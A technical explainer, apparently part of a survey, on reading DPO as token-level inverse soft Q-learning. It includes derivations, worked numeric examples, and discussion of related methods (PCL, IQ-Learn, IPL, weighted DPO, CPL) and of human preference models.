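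Sun and van der Schaar count both RLHF and DPO as IRL methods, although a table in the same survey lists them under preference-based reinforcement learning, separately from IRL. Which label fits depends on whether IRL has to start from demonstrations. If it doesn't, both methods qualify, because both infer a reward from comparisons. But RLHF stores the reward in a separate network, whereas computing it after DPO requires both the trained policy and the reference model.

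## How can the same loss be read as inverse soft Q-learning over tokens?

The 2023 derivation of DPO treats a whole response as one action, whereas PPO works token by token. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues point out this mismatch and derive the DPO loss again, entirely within the token MDP.

Ordinary Q-learning starts from known rewards and learns Q, the value of taking an action and then continuing well. Inverse soft Q-learning adjusts Q until the rewards that Q implies fit the data, which in DPO are human comparisons.

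### Inverting the soft Bellman equation

When the whole response is one action, nothing follows it, so Q is simply the reward. A token is different, because it can earn no reward of its own and still be a good choice for the text it leads to. Its Q is its own reward plus the soft value of the resulting text:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′).

Here s′ is the text s with the token a appended. Appending a token has only one possible result, so there is no average over next states. There is also no discounting, and V is zero once the response has ended.

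Rearranging gives the reward as r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′). The soft-optimal formula gives Q(s,a) = V(s) + β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)). Substituting this for Q leaves

r(s,a) = β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − V(s′).

Now add up the rewards along a response. Write s_0 for the prompt and s_t for the text after t tokens. The first token contributes V(s_0) − V(s_1), the second contributes V(s_1) − V(s_2), and so on. Each intermediate value appears once with each sign and cancels. The value of the finished text is zero, so only V(s_0) remains:

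Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + Σ_t β·log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)).

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the sum on the right equals β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). V(s_0) equals the β·log Z(x) term in the whole-response derivation. Two responses to the same prompt share V(s_0), so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Replacing π* with the trained policy π then gives exactly the DPO loss.

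The two losses are identical, so a model learns the same thing from a given dataset under either derivation. The new derivation shows that the loss remains valid when people's rewards are spread over the tokens instead of arriving at the end. It also explains what each token's log-ratio means, which the whole-response derivation does not.

The equations in *From r to Q* look slightly different because the paper folds β·log π_ref into Q. Write Q̃(s,a) for Q(s,a) + β·log π_ref(a|s). The formulas become

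V(s) = β·log Σ_a exp(Q̃(s,a)/β) and π*(a|s) = exp((Q̃(s,a) − V(s))/β).

Both versions have the same policy and V, but Q̃ − V equals β·log π*, while Q − V equals β·log(π*/π_ref). The paper defines the advantage as Q minus V and equates it with the log-ratio, which is correct only if the reference stays outside Q. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* restates the result with the reference outside.

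### The soft advantage of each token

Moving the values to the other side of the reward equation gives

β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right-hand side is the soft advantage Q(s,a) − V(s), which is the soft value of choosing token a minus the soft value of the text so far, s. It is also the token's reward after potential-based shaping with V as the potential Φ, so using it as the reward gives the same soft-optimal policy as the original reward.

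In the four-response example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference, V is 0.693 at the start, 0.916 after a, and 0.405 after b. The table assigns the whole reward to the second token.

| Text so far | Next token | π* | Reward | V(next) − V(current) | Soft advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | 0.625 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| (start) | b | 0.375 | 0 | −0.288 | −0.288 |
| a | a | 0.8 | 1.386 | −0.916 | 0.470 |
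| a | b | 0.2 | 0 | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| b | a | 0.667 | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.288 |
| b | b | 0.333 | 0 | −0.405 | −0.405 |

For the response aa, the two scores are log(0.625/0.5) = log 1.25 and log(0.8/0.5) = log 1.6. They add up to log 2, or 0.693, which equals the reward, 1.386, minus log Z.

The first a earns no reward but has a positive score, because the best response starts with a. In ba, the b scores −0.288 because it makes a high reward less likely, and the a that follows scores 0.288, which cancels the loss.

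If we treat these scores as the rewards, the soft value is zero for the prompt and every partial text, because the model's next-token probabilities add up to one. After a, for example, it is log(0.5·1.6 + 0.5·0.4) = log 1 = 0. A policy trained on these scores wouldn't need to look ahead, since each score already includes the change in future prospects.

The scores depend on the reference model as well as the reward. Suppose the reference still starts with a or b equally often, but after an a it writes another a 90% of the time. With the same rewards, V after a rises to log(0.9·4 + 0.1·1) = 1.308, and V at the start rises to 0.956. The first a now scores 0.353 and the second only 0.078. The first token gets more of the credit because, once it is written, the reference would probably write the second a anyway. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* makes the general point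 that DPO's policy has to learn a soft Q-function that mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour at every later token, while a reward model has to learn only the reward.

### Whether comparisons determine the token scores

DPO gives every token a score, although people compare whole responses. If the data determine the relative rewards of all four responses, they also determine π*, and therefore each token's probability and score. With fewer comparisons, the way credit is divided between tokens can be arbitrary.

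If the data compare only aa with ba, for example, every policy that makes aa twice as likely as ba fits the data equally well. One such policy chooses a as the first token with probability 2/3, then chooses the second token evenly. The whole difference between its scores for aa and ba comes from the first token. Another policy chooses the first token evenly, then writes a with probability 0.8 after a and 0.4 after b. Here the whole difference comes from the second token, even though that token is a in both responses.

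The loss is the same for both policies, so any preference between them must come from how the network generalizes from other comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues give qualitative evidence that this generalization can work, showing a few summaries in which a trained model gives low scores to incorrect words. The derivation guarantees that the scores are soft advantages for people's rewards only if training has found π*.

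### Search

The cancellation of intermediate values also simplifies search. Some systems improve a response by exploring several continuations and estimating how well each will turn out. For a continuation of K tokens, such a system might maximize the sum of r + β·log π_ref over the tokens, plus the soft value of the text at the end. By the reward equation, this total is

V(s_0) + Σ_t β·log π*(a_t|s_t).

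V(s_0) is the same for every continuation, so the search is equivalent to finding the most probable continuation under π*. (Rafailov and colleagues print V(s_0) with a minus sign, which doesn't affect the search.) For the first token a in the example, the original total is 0 − 0.693 + 0.916 = 0.223, and the new total is 0.693 + log 0.625 = 0.223.

If a model matched π*, its probabilities could therefore guide the search without a separate value network. A real DPO model only approximates π*, so an extensive search for high-probability text could select text whose probability the model overestimates.

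### One reward for each soft Q-function

*From r to Q* proves in Lemma 1 that, in the token MDP, each reward has exactly one optimal soft Q-function and each possible Q-function is optimal for exactly one reward.

We can recover the reward from Q by computing V at every state and using r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′). We can recover Q from the reward by running the recursion backward from the tokens that end a response, where Q equals the reward. Each step has only one possible result, so two different Q-functions can't come from the same reward.

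The backward calculation works because text only grows. A decision process that can return to an earlier state may have no last step to start from. For example, if a state's only action leads back to that state and earns no reward, the soft Bellman equation without discounting reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies. If the action earns a reward of 1, the equation becomes Q = 1 + Q, which has no solution.

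Discounting solves this problem. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that applying the soft Bellman equation to two candidate Q-functions multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, so two different functions can't both satisfy the equation if γ is below 1. Earlier proofs of the correspondence relied on discounting, which RLHF typically doesn't use. Lemma 1 instead relies on the structure of text, although its backward argument needs every response to end within some maximum length.

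The lemma applies to any language model. A model outputs a number called a logit for each possible next token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The logits multiplied by β meet the definition of Q̃, so the model is soft-optimal for some reward. This is true even of a model with random weights, so the existence of such a reward isn't evidence that the model has a goal. Fine-tuning with DPO changes the logits so that the implied reward agrees better with people's comparisons.

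The logits contain more information than the policy. Adding the same amount to every logit at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes Q̃, V and the implied reward. In the example, adding 1 to the logits of both tokens that can follow an initial a raises the reward for the second a from 1.386 to 2.386 and lowers the reward for the first a from 0 to −1. The total for aa is still 1.386. This is another case of potential-based shaping, and it doesn't affect comparisons between complete responses.

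Lemma 1 therefore gives one reward per Q-function but many rewards per policy. DPO's log-ratio picks out the one whose soft value is zero everywhere. Theorem 1 of *From r to Q* shows that this choice doesn't restrict the preferences DPO can represent, as long as people compare complete responses to the same prompt. The theorem extends the 2023 paper's result about equivalent rewards, which could differ only by an amount that depended on the prompt.

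The name "Q-learning" is slightly loose for DPO, which learns a Q-function only in the sense that its logits define one. Q-learning algorithms usually update each estimate of Q from their own estimates at the next state. DPO has no such step, because the intermediate values cancel before training begins. Rafailov and colleagues also say that DPO doesn't train a policy to maximize reward, so one shouldn't expect its implied values to rise steadily as they might in reinforcement learning.

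### Path consistency learning

The cancellation along a sequence comes from reinforcement learning with known rewards. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus. They proved that for any state and action in a deterministic environment,

V(s) − γ·V(s′) = r(s,a) − β·log π*(a|s).

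This is the reward equation above with discounting and without a reference policy. Adding it up over several steps gives path consistency, which relates the values at the two ends of a path to the rewards and log-probabilities along it.

The relation holds for every path, including bad ones. In the KL version of the example, subtracting the soft advantages of ab from its rewards gives (0 − 0.223) + (0 + 0.916) = 0.693, the correct soft value of the start. The response aa gives the same result. If V were the highest achievable reward, 1.386, we could not determine it from the path ab. Nachum and colleagues argue that this is why ordinary Q-learning has no sound way to learn from several steps at once when some of the actions were suboptimal.

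They also proved the converse, that if a policy and a value function satisfy the equation everywhere, both are optimal. Their algorithm, path consistency learning (PCL), therefore adjusts both to reduce the squared error in the equation, using old data as well as new. Single-sample estimates of that squared error are biased when the environment is random, but not in text generation, where appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result. One variant, Unified PCL, computes both the policy and the values from a single model of Q, just as a language model's logits determine both in the token MDP.

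A later method, Trust-PCL, is closer to RLHF. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that it regularizes the reward with relative entropy (KL divergence), and that the optimal policy and values still satisfy consistency relations along every path.

### Learning Q from demonstrations

PCL needs to know the rewards. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, used the soft Bellman equation in the opposite direction to infer rewards from demonstrations. Maximum entropy IRL normally alternates between two problems, since each change to the reward requires finding a new policy. Garg and colleagues observed that Q determines both the policy and the reward, so one can search over Q alone. In their notation, which has β = 1 and no reference policy, they maximize

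E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)·E[V(s_0)].

The expression inside φ is the reward that Q implies for the expert's action. The function φ is concave and can discourage extreme rewards. The last term prevents the method from improving its score just by raising Q everywhere. Under the paper's assumptions, the objective is concave in Q and has a single maximum, but neither property is guaranteed when optimizing over a neural network's parameters.

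The rewards that IQ-Learn recovered on standard control benchmarks correlated strongly with the true ones. The method could also imitate an expert from a single demonstration in some tasks. The token-level derivation mainly relies on IQ-Learn for the one-to-one map between Q and reward, which Garg and colleagues proved for discounted problems.

The interpretation of the log-ratio as a shaped reward comes from Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*. They first train a policy by behavioural cloning, which raises the probability of the expert's recorded actions. They then assume this policy is soft-optimal relative to a prior policy and solve for the reward. The result is the soft advantage identity with discounting and an average over next states. They call β·log(policy/prior) a "coherent" reward because the cloned policy is optimal for it.

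Watson and colleagues use this reward to keep improving the policy through reinforcement learning. The reward should be positive for the expert's actions and negative for other actions in the same states. It should be zero in unfamiliar states, which requires the cloned policy to return to its prior there. Ordinary neural networks don't reliably do this, so Watson and colleagues designed special architectures for it. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to fine-tune much larger imitation policies.

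### Learning Q from comparisons

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, applied the map between Q and reward to human comparisons at about the same time as the first DPO paper. They worked mainly on simulated robots, with people choosing the better of two short segments of behaviour. Existing methods could train as many as four networks, including one for the reward. Inverse preference learning (IPL) removes the reward network by replacing the reward in the Bradley–Terry model with Q(s,a) − γ·E[V(s′)].

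IPL still needs a procedure from reinforcement learning to update V. Its segments can start in different states and stop before the task ends, so the values at their endpoints generally don't cancel. The sum in V is also hard to compute exactly because the possible robot movements are continuous. IPL therefore alternates between fitting Q to the comparisons and improving its estimate of V.

It also needs a penalty on large rewards. If two segments have the same length, adding 1 to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted preference. But it raises Q by 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, so Q could shift without affecting the fit. In DPO, the requirement that the policy's probabilities add up to one removes this freedom.

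Hejna and Sadigh show that a version of IPL reduces to DPO when the compared segments are single actions from the same starting state. There is then no next-state value, so Q equals the reward. They describe DPO as a special case limited to such one-step problems. *From r to Q* revises that description for text, where the comparison can cover many steps without a separate update of V.

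## When do the whole-response and token-by-token views agree?

Choosing a whole response and choosing its tokens one at a time lead to the same soft-optimal policy because appending a token to a text has only one possible result. The intermediate values in DPO's token-level derivation cancel for the same reason. The two policies can differ when something other than the model, such as a web search or a user, adds to the text at random.

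### Converting between responses and tokens

Under a distribution over complete responses, the probability of a partial text is the total probability of the responses that begin with it. The probability of a next token is the probability of the text with that token added, divided by the probability of the text without it. In the four-response example, responses that begin with a have total probability 0.625 and those that begin with aa have 0.5, so the probability of a second a is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the same as the probability computed from the soft values. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response recovers its original probability, because each denominator cancels the numerator before it.

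Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* to show that token policies and distributions over responses correspond one to one. They assume that responses have a maximum length and that every response has positive probability. Without the second assumption, some partial texts could have probability zero, and the next-token probabilities after them would be arbitrary.

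The two descriptions also share an objective. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, and averaging over the policy's own responses gives

D_KL(π(y|x)‖π_ref(y|x)) = E_π[Σ_t D_KL(π(·|s_t)‖π_ref(·|s_t))].

The expected reward is also the same in both descriptions, so they describe the same problem. The whole-response problem has only one solution, so the token-level problem has the same one.

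If the reward arrives only at the end, the soft value has a simple form:

V(s) = β·log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β) | s].

The average is over the ways the reference model might complete the text s. Under π*, the total probability of the responses that begin with s is π_ref(s|x)·exp(V(s)/β)/Z(x). Dividing this quantity for s′, the text with one more token, by the same quantity for s gives

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s)·exp((V(s′) − V(s))/β).

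Each token's score, β·log(π*/π_ref), is therefore the change in V, V(s′) − V(s). For the token that ends the response, the reward replaces V(s′). *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* writes the same average recursively, one token at a time.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. A step that raises the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from 1% to 50% increases V from 0.540 to 0.931, so the scores of its tokens sum to 0.391. For a later step that raises the chance from 50% to 100%, the sum is only 0.069.

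Computing Q from a reward takes far more computation than computing the reward from Q. Blondel and colleagues point out that the first requires working backward through all possible texts, whereas the second can treat every token in parallel. They also argue that the correspondence helps explain how a model trained only to predict the next token can plan ahead, since its Q can include the value of everything that might follow. However, a real network can only approximate this correspondence.

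### Sampling temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the next-token probabilities and renormalizes them at each step. Squaring the probability of each complete response and renormalizing once gives a different distribution.

Suppose a model starts with *a* 60% of the time and with *b* 40% of the time. After *a* it chooses evenly between two endings, and after *b* there is only one, so the three responses have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities at each token raises the probability of starting with *a* to 0.36/0.52 = 0.692, while doing the same to the probabilities of whole responses lowers it to 0.18/0.34 = 0.529. In the limit of zero temperature, the token-by-token method always starts with *a*, while the whole-response method always produces the response that starts with *b*, because it is the most likely of the three.

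Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, identify the missing term as future entropy, the entropy of the rest of the response. If we raise the probability of each whole response to the power 1 + α, the next-token probability becomes approximately proportional to

π(a|s)^(1+α)·exp(−α·H(rest of response | s′)).

Token-by-token sampling leaves out the second factor. In the example, α is 1, and the future entropy is log 2 after a and zero after b. The second factor halves the weight on a from 0.36 to 0.18, which gives 0.529 again. In general this is a first-order approximation for small α, but it is exact here because the two endings after a are equally likely.

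Sharpening whole responses is also a KL-regularized problem, with reward log π_ref(y) and β = 1/α. The negative future entropy approximates the soft value of the next text. Lowering the temperature token by token therefore amounts to replacing Q with the immediate reward.

Lowering the sampling temperature of a model trained at one β therefore does not produce the optimal model for a smaller β. In the four-response example, the reference is uniform, so squaring the whole-response probabilities at β = 1 and renormalizing gives the policy for β = 0.5, in which aa has probability 0.727. Setting the sampling temperature to 0.5 instead gives aa a probability of only 0.692. With a non-uniform reference, squaring the whole-response probabilities also fails, because it squares the reference probabilities too.

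Cao and colleagues investigated why text from pretrained models tends to become more random as it gets longer. They tested models with up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia passages, stories and code. The entropy per token rose during generation, while the models' average log loss on human-written text stayed level or fell slightly. Sampling temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the entropy but also made the human-written text less likely. Earlier theory shows that sharpening the distribution over whole responses can correct the entropy without making that text less likely, but this requires a sum over all possible responses. Cao and colleagues prove that adjusting each token by its predicted future entropy also works, if a regression model can learn to predict that entropy accurately. They call their procedure impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and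 every candidate token.

### A safe action and a risky one

So far the model has written every token. Now suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with reward log 2 (about 0.693) and a risky action whose reward is log 4 or 0 with equal probability. The reference policy chooses each action half the time, and β = 1.

The soft Bellman equation averages the value of a random outcome before taking any exponential, so the risky action's Q is half of log 4, which equals log 2. The other action's Q is also log 2, so the optimal policy chooses the risky one with probability 0.5.

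The path-level formula instead multiplies the reference probability of each complete path, including the outcome, by the exponential of its reward.

| Path | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Path-level probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.444 |
| Risky, pays log 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 0.444 |
| Risky, pays nothing | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.111 |

The formula gives the risky action a probability of 0.556 and implies that it succeeds 80% of the time, although the agent can't change the true rate of 50%. The formula would be correct if the agent could influence the outcome, subject to a KL penalty, as a language model can when it writes the outcome itself. The formula gives a soft value of log 2.25, or 0.811, but no policy can score more than 0.693.

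The error can be much larger when β is small. At β = 0.1, the path-level formula gives the risky action a probability of 0.998, while the correct probability is still 0.5.

### The term left over in DPO

With random transitions, the reward equation contains an average over next states:

r(s,a) = β·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − E[V(s′)].

Adding this up along a trajectory no longer makes all the intermediate values cancel. The result is

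Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) = V(s_0) + Σ_t β·log(π*(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)) + Σ_t [V(s_{t+1}) − E V(s_{t+1})].

The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse each transition's outcome was than its expected value. If every transition is deterministic, each term is zero and we recover the DPO formula. Otherwise, the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one trajectory's luck from the other's, and the two need not cancel.

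In the safe-or-risky example, we can treat each outcome as a state whose soft value is its payoff. The leftover term is then 0.693 when the risky action succeeds and −0.693 when it fails. A person prefers a success to the safe action with probability 2/3 and prefers the safe action to a failure with the same probability. The optimal policy has a log-ratio of zero for both actions, so DPO's formula predicts 1/2 for both comparisons.

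Collecting more comparisons helps only partly. If half of the risky trajectories succeed, people prefer them to safe ones half the time overall, and DPO finds the right policy, but this depends on the rewards being symmetric. Suppose the risky action instead gives a reward of log 16 a quarter of the time and zero otherwise, so its average reward is still log 2. People then prefer the risky trajectory with probability 0.25·(8/9) + 0.75·(1/3) = 0.472. With unlimited data, DPO's policy would choose the risky action 47.2% of the time instead of the correct 50%, while the path-level formula would give 70.4%.

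Two trajectories can also differ only by luck. If both contain the risky action and only one succeeds, a person judging by the original payoffs prefers the successful one 80% of the time. But the log-ratios of the two identical actions cancel, so the pair contributes no gradient.

### Tool results and user replies

A language model agent's transcript mixes tokens the model wrote with tokens from search engines, code interpreters and users. The developer has to decide whether the DPO loss should include log-ratios for the tokens the model didn't write.

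If DPO includes the tool results, it treats them as the model's own choices. It then fits the path-level distribution, provided the reference model predicts the results accurately. In the original safe-or-risky example, the model would choose the risky action with probability 0.556 and predict success 80% of the time, although the tool succeeds only half the time.

Leaving the results out of the loss avoids this mistake, but the luck term remains if the results are random. If they are deterministic, the term is zero and the DPO derivation still holds. A code interpreter that always returns the same output for the same program meets this condition, even if the model can't predict the output, but a person's reply usually doesn't.

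In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained models that use a code interpreter, a setting close to the favourable case. Their framework learns from preferences between whole trajectories and includes a multi-turn version of DPO. It raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 77.5% to 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. A newer 9-billion-parameter model improved from 84.1% to 86.3% and from 51.0% to 54.5% on the same two sets. These figures compare models before and after this training, so they don't isolate the effect of how the loss treats tool results.

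*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) says the obstacle is that the partition function doesn't cancel in multi-turn tasks. To get a partition function that doesn't depend on the current state, it constrains the occupancy measure instead of the policy. The occupancy measure records how often an agent visits each state and takes each action there. If every occupancy measure were achievable, the best one would be the reference's occupancy measure multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a single constant. That constant contributes equally at every step, so it cancels between trajectories of equal length. The method adjusts separately for differences in length.

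But an agent can't achieve every occupancy measure. In the safe-or-risky example, this formula would make successes more common than failures after the risky action, which repeats the path-level mistake. Requiring the occupancy measure to be consistent with the environment's transition probabilities would bring back a separate value for each state.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest applying token-level DPO to multi-turn dialogue and agents, although their derivation assumes deterministic transitions. In a long conversation, the luck term could be large. Suppose each of ten user replies independently raises or lowers the soft value by 0.3. The total luck in one conversation then has a standard deviation of 0.95, and the difference between two conversations has a standard deviation of 1.34, so luck could easily outweigh a reward difference of 1. A developer could estimate V and subtract the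 luck, but this would require a value model, which DPO otherwise doesn't need.

### Weighting some tokens more than others

DPO adds up the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response with equal weight. Several variants give more weight to tokens that seem to matter more. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, start from the objective

E[r(x, y) − β·Σ_t w_t·log(π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t))],

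where the weights w_t add up to the number of tokens. The weighted sum is generally not the log-ratio of two response probabilities, so its average isn't an ordinary KL divergence and the whole-response formula for π* no longer applies. Huang and colleagues say that finding the exact optimum would require token-level dynamic programming.

That calculation is simple if each weight depends only on the text before the token. Each state then has its own temperature, β·w(s), and the soft Bellman equation gives

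β·w(s)·log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

Here V(s) uses β·w(s) in place of β. The intermediate values still cancel when transitions are deterministic, so the weighted DPO loss is exact for the weighted objective.

Unequal token weights change the optimal policy. In the four-response example with β = 1, suppose the first token has weight 0.5 and the second has weight 1.5. The probabilities of aa, ab, ba and bb change from 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125 under equal weights to 0.512, 0.203, 0.174 and 0.110. The responses ab and bb have the same reward and the same reference probability, but ab is now almost twice as likely as bb.

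A larger weight also makes the penalty stricter. The probability of starting with *a* rises from 0.625 to 0.716 because the first token has a smaller weight, while the probability of a second *a* falls from 0.8 to 0.716. Huang and colleagues argue that the stricter penalty on important tokens protects against over-optimization, since those tokens contribute most to the implicit reward.

Whether a variant keeps an exact token-level formula depends on what determines its weights. Huang and colleagues describe a previous method, D²PO, that gives earlier tokens more weight. A weight based only on position meets the condition above, as long as the method doesn't rescale it by the response's final length. Other methods, such as TIS-DPO and cDPO, set weights by comparing a token's probability under two policies. Their weights therefore depend on the token itself, which adds β·(E_π[w|s] − w(s,a))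 to the right-hand side of the equation above, and this term generally doesn't cancel.

Huang and colleagues' own method, AttentionPO, prompts the reference model to judge which of two responses is better and weights each token by the attention it receives during that judgment. The weights therefore depend on the entire response and on the response it is compared with. The same response can have different token weights in two comparisons, so no single weighted objective applies to both.

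They instead bound the total variation distance between their approximate policy and the true optimum. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of responses, and it can't exceed 1. The bound is proportional to √δ, where δ is the most that any weight differs from 1.

Statistics in the AttentionPO paper suggest that the weights depart far from 1. In the training data for one of its models, preferred responses averaged 269 tokens, and the most heavily weighted token received an average of 12.4% of the attention. This gives a weight of about 33, or δ of at least 32. At that length, the bound drops below 1 only if every token's log-ratio is smaller than about 0.00003 in absolute value, so in practice it gives no useful guarantee. AttentionPO still outperformed SimPO by up to 4% on AlpacaEval in the paper's experiments, which is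 evidence that the weights are useful as a training heuristic.

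## What if people judge decisions rather than outcomes?

DPO's derivation assumes that people compare responses by their total rewards. This assumption is natural for complete responses, which contain everything there is to judge, but less so for short clips of a robot at work. If the robot doesn't reach its goal in either of two clips, it may earn no reward in either, yet most people would prefer the clip in which it is heading toward the goal.

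Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two models of how people choose between short stretches of behaviour, called segments. Both models use the logistic function, as the Bradley–Terry model does, but they apply it to different totals. In the partial return model, a person adds up the rewards inside each segment:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(Σ₁ r(s,a) − Σ₂ r(s,a)),

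where Σ₁ and Σ₂ run over the steps of each segment. In the regret model, the person adds up optimal advantages:

P(segment 1 preferred to segment 2) = σ(Σ₁ A*(s,a) − Σ₂ A*(s,a)), with A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s).

Knox and colleagues use ordinary optimal values, without an entropy bonus. An optimal action then has an advantage of zero, and any other action has a negative advantage equal in size to the return lost by taking it. A segment's regret is the negative of its summed advantage.

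### Two steps in a corridor

Suppose a robot stands in a long corridor, five steps from its goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. The best return it can get from there is −5.

| The robot takes | Partial return | Best return from where it stops | Summed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −4 |

After two steps towards the goal, the robot can still finish with a total of −5, so it has lost nothing. After two steps away, the best possible total is −9. Both segments have the same partial return, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that a person will prefer the segment towards the goal with probability σ(4), or about 98%.

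The models can also favour opposite segments. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape reduces that car's reward, so the partial return model favours the car that is about to crash.

Luck affects partial return but not regret. If two agents buy tickets for the same lottery and one wins, the winner has the higher partial return, but both have the same regret because they made the same decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either measure, and that training or the design of the labelling interface can influence which one they use.

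### When the two models coincide

If every action has only one possible result and there is no discounting, the intermediate values cancel, as they did in the token-level derivation of DPO:

Σ A*(s,a) = Σ r(s,a) + V(end) − V(start).

The same identity holds for soft values. If two segments start in the same state and both continue to the end of the task, V(start) is the same for both and V(end) is zero, so the two models make identical predictions. Preference data for language models usually compares two complete responses to the same prompt. These responses meet both conditions, so the data can't show which model describes people better.

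Comparisons of partial responses could show whether people judge by partial return or by soft advantage. In the four-response example, neither a nor b earns a reward as the first token, so a person who judges by partial return would be equally likely to prefer either. Their soft advantages are 0.223 and −0.288, so a person who judges by soft advantage would prefer a with probability σ(0.511), or 62.5%.

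### Evidence from human subjects

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Each move costs 1 or 2, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions gave all these rewards in dollars.

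Each subject then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the subject's choice. Random guessing scores 0.69, the partial return model scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for that choice. The regret model predicts individual choices better than the partial return model, but only modestly better than guessing.

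A more direct test used groups of pairs with the same difference in partial return. Within these groups, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more (with a rank correlation of at least 0.3), which the partial return model can't explain.

The researchers also inferred rewards from the preferences and computed the best policy for each inferred reward. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when training sets were small, while both models always led to near-optimal driving when the sets were large. The researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the partial return model, because without that data it produced policies worse than moving at random.

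Actions in the game had deterministic results, so the study doesn't show whether people disregard luck. The subjects also knew the rewards before judging. The regret model assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which is less likely when they don't understand the task.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Developers usually fit a reward model by assuming that people judge by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. Training finds a function whose sums over segments predict people's choices. If people judge by regret, that function is the optimal advantage, although the developer believes it is the reward.

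With the exact advantage function, this mistake doesn't change the optimal policy. The highest advantage in every state is zero, so no policy can earn a positive total, and always taking the action with the highest advantage earns zero. So the agent doesn't need to look ahead, as with soft advantages.

An approximate advantage function can mislead an agent that uses it as a reward. In the corridor, the exact advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. Adding 1.5 to both gives 1.5 and −0.5, which leaves the predicted preferences between segments of equal length unchanged. An agent that treats these values as rewards gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, so its best plan is to do that forever. An agent that takes the higher-scoring action at each step still walks to the goal.

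Knox and colleagues compared these two ways of using the learned function in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grid worlds. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, they could predict which agent would do better from whether any loop had a positive total score and whether the truly optimal policy would finish the task. The scores also moved closer to the correct level when the training data included zero-reward steps after the end of the task. The regret model generated every preference in these runs, so the runs measure how much harm the mistake does but aren't evidence that people judge by regret.

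Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots. RLHF commonly trains a chatbot to maximize a score for its next reply, ignoring how the reply affects later turns. This seems unjustified if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. The code is the same under both interpretations. However, the second requires labelers to consider where each reply would lead, and experiments on grid worlds cannot establish that they do.

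### From advantages to a policy

If preferences reveal advantages, one could train a network to predict them. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, show that the policy can do this job itself. With an entropy bonus and no reference policy, the soft-optimal policy is exp(A*(s,a)/β), where A* now means the soft advantage. Taking logarithms gives

A*(s,a) = β·log π*(a|s).

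(Hejna and colleagues write α for β.) Contrastive preference learning (CPL) substitutes this expression into the regret model, discounts later steps, and puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π*. The loss is

L(π) = −E[log σ(Σ₊ γ^t·β·log π(a|s) − Σ₋ γ^t·β·log π(a|s))],

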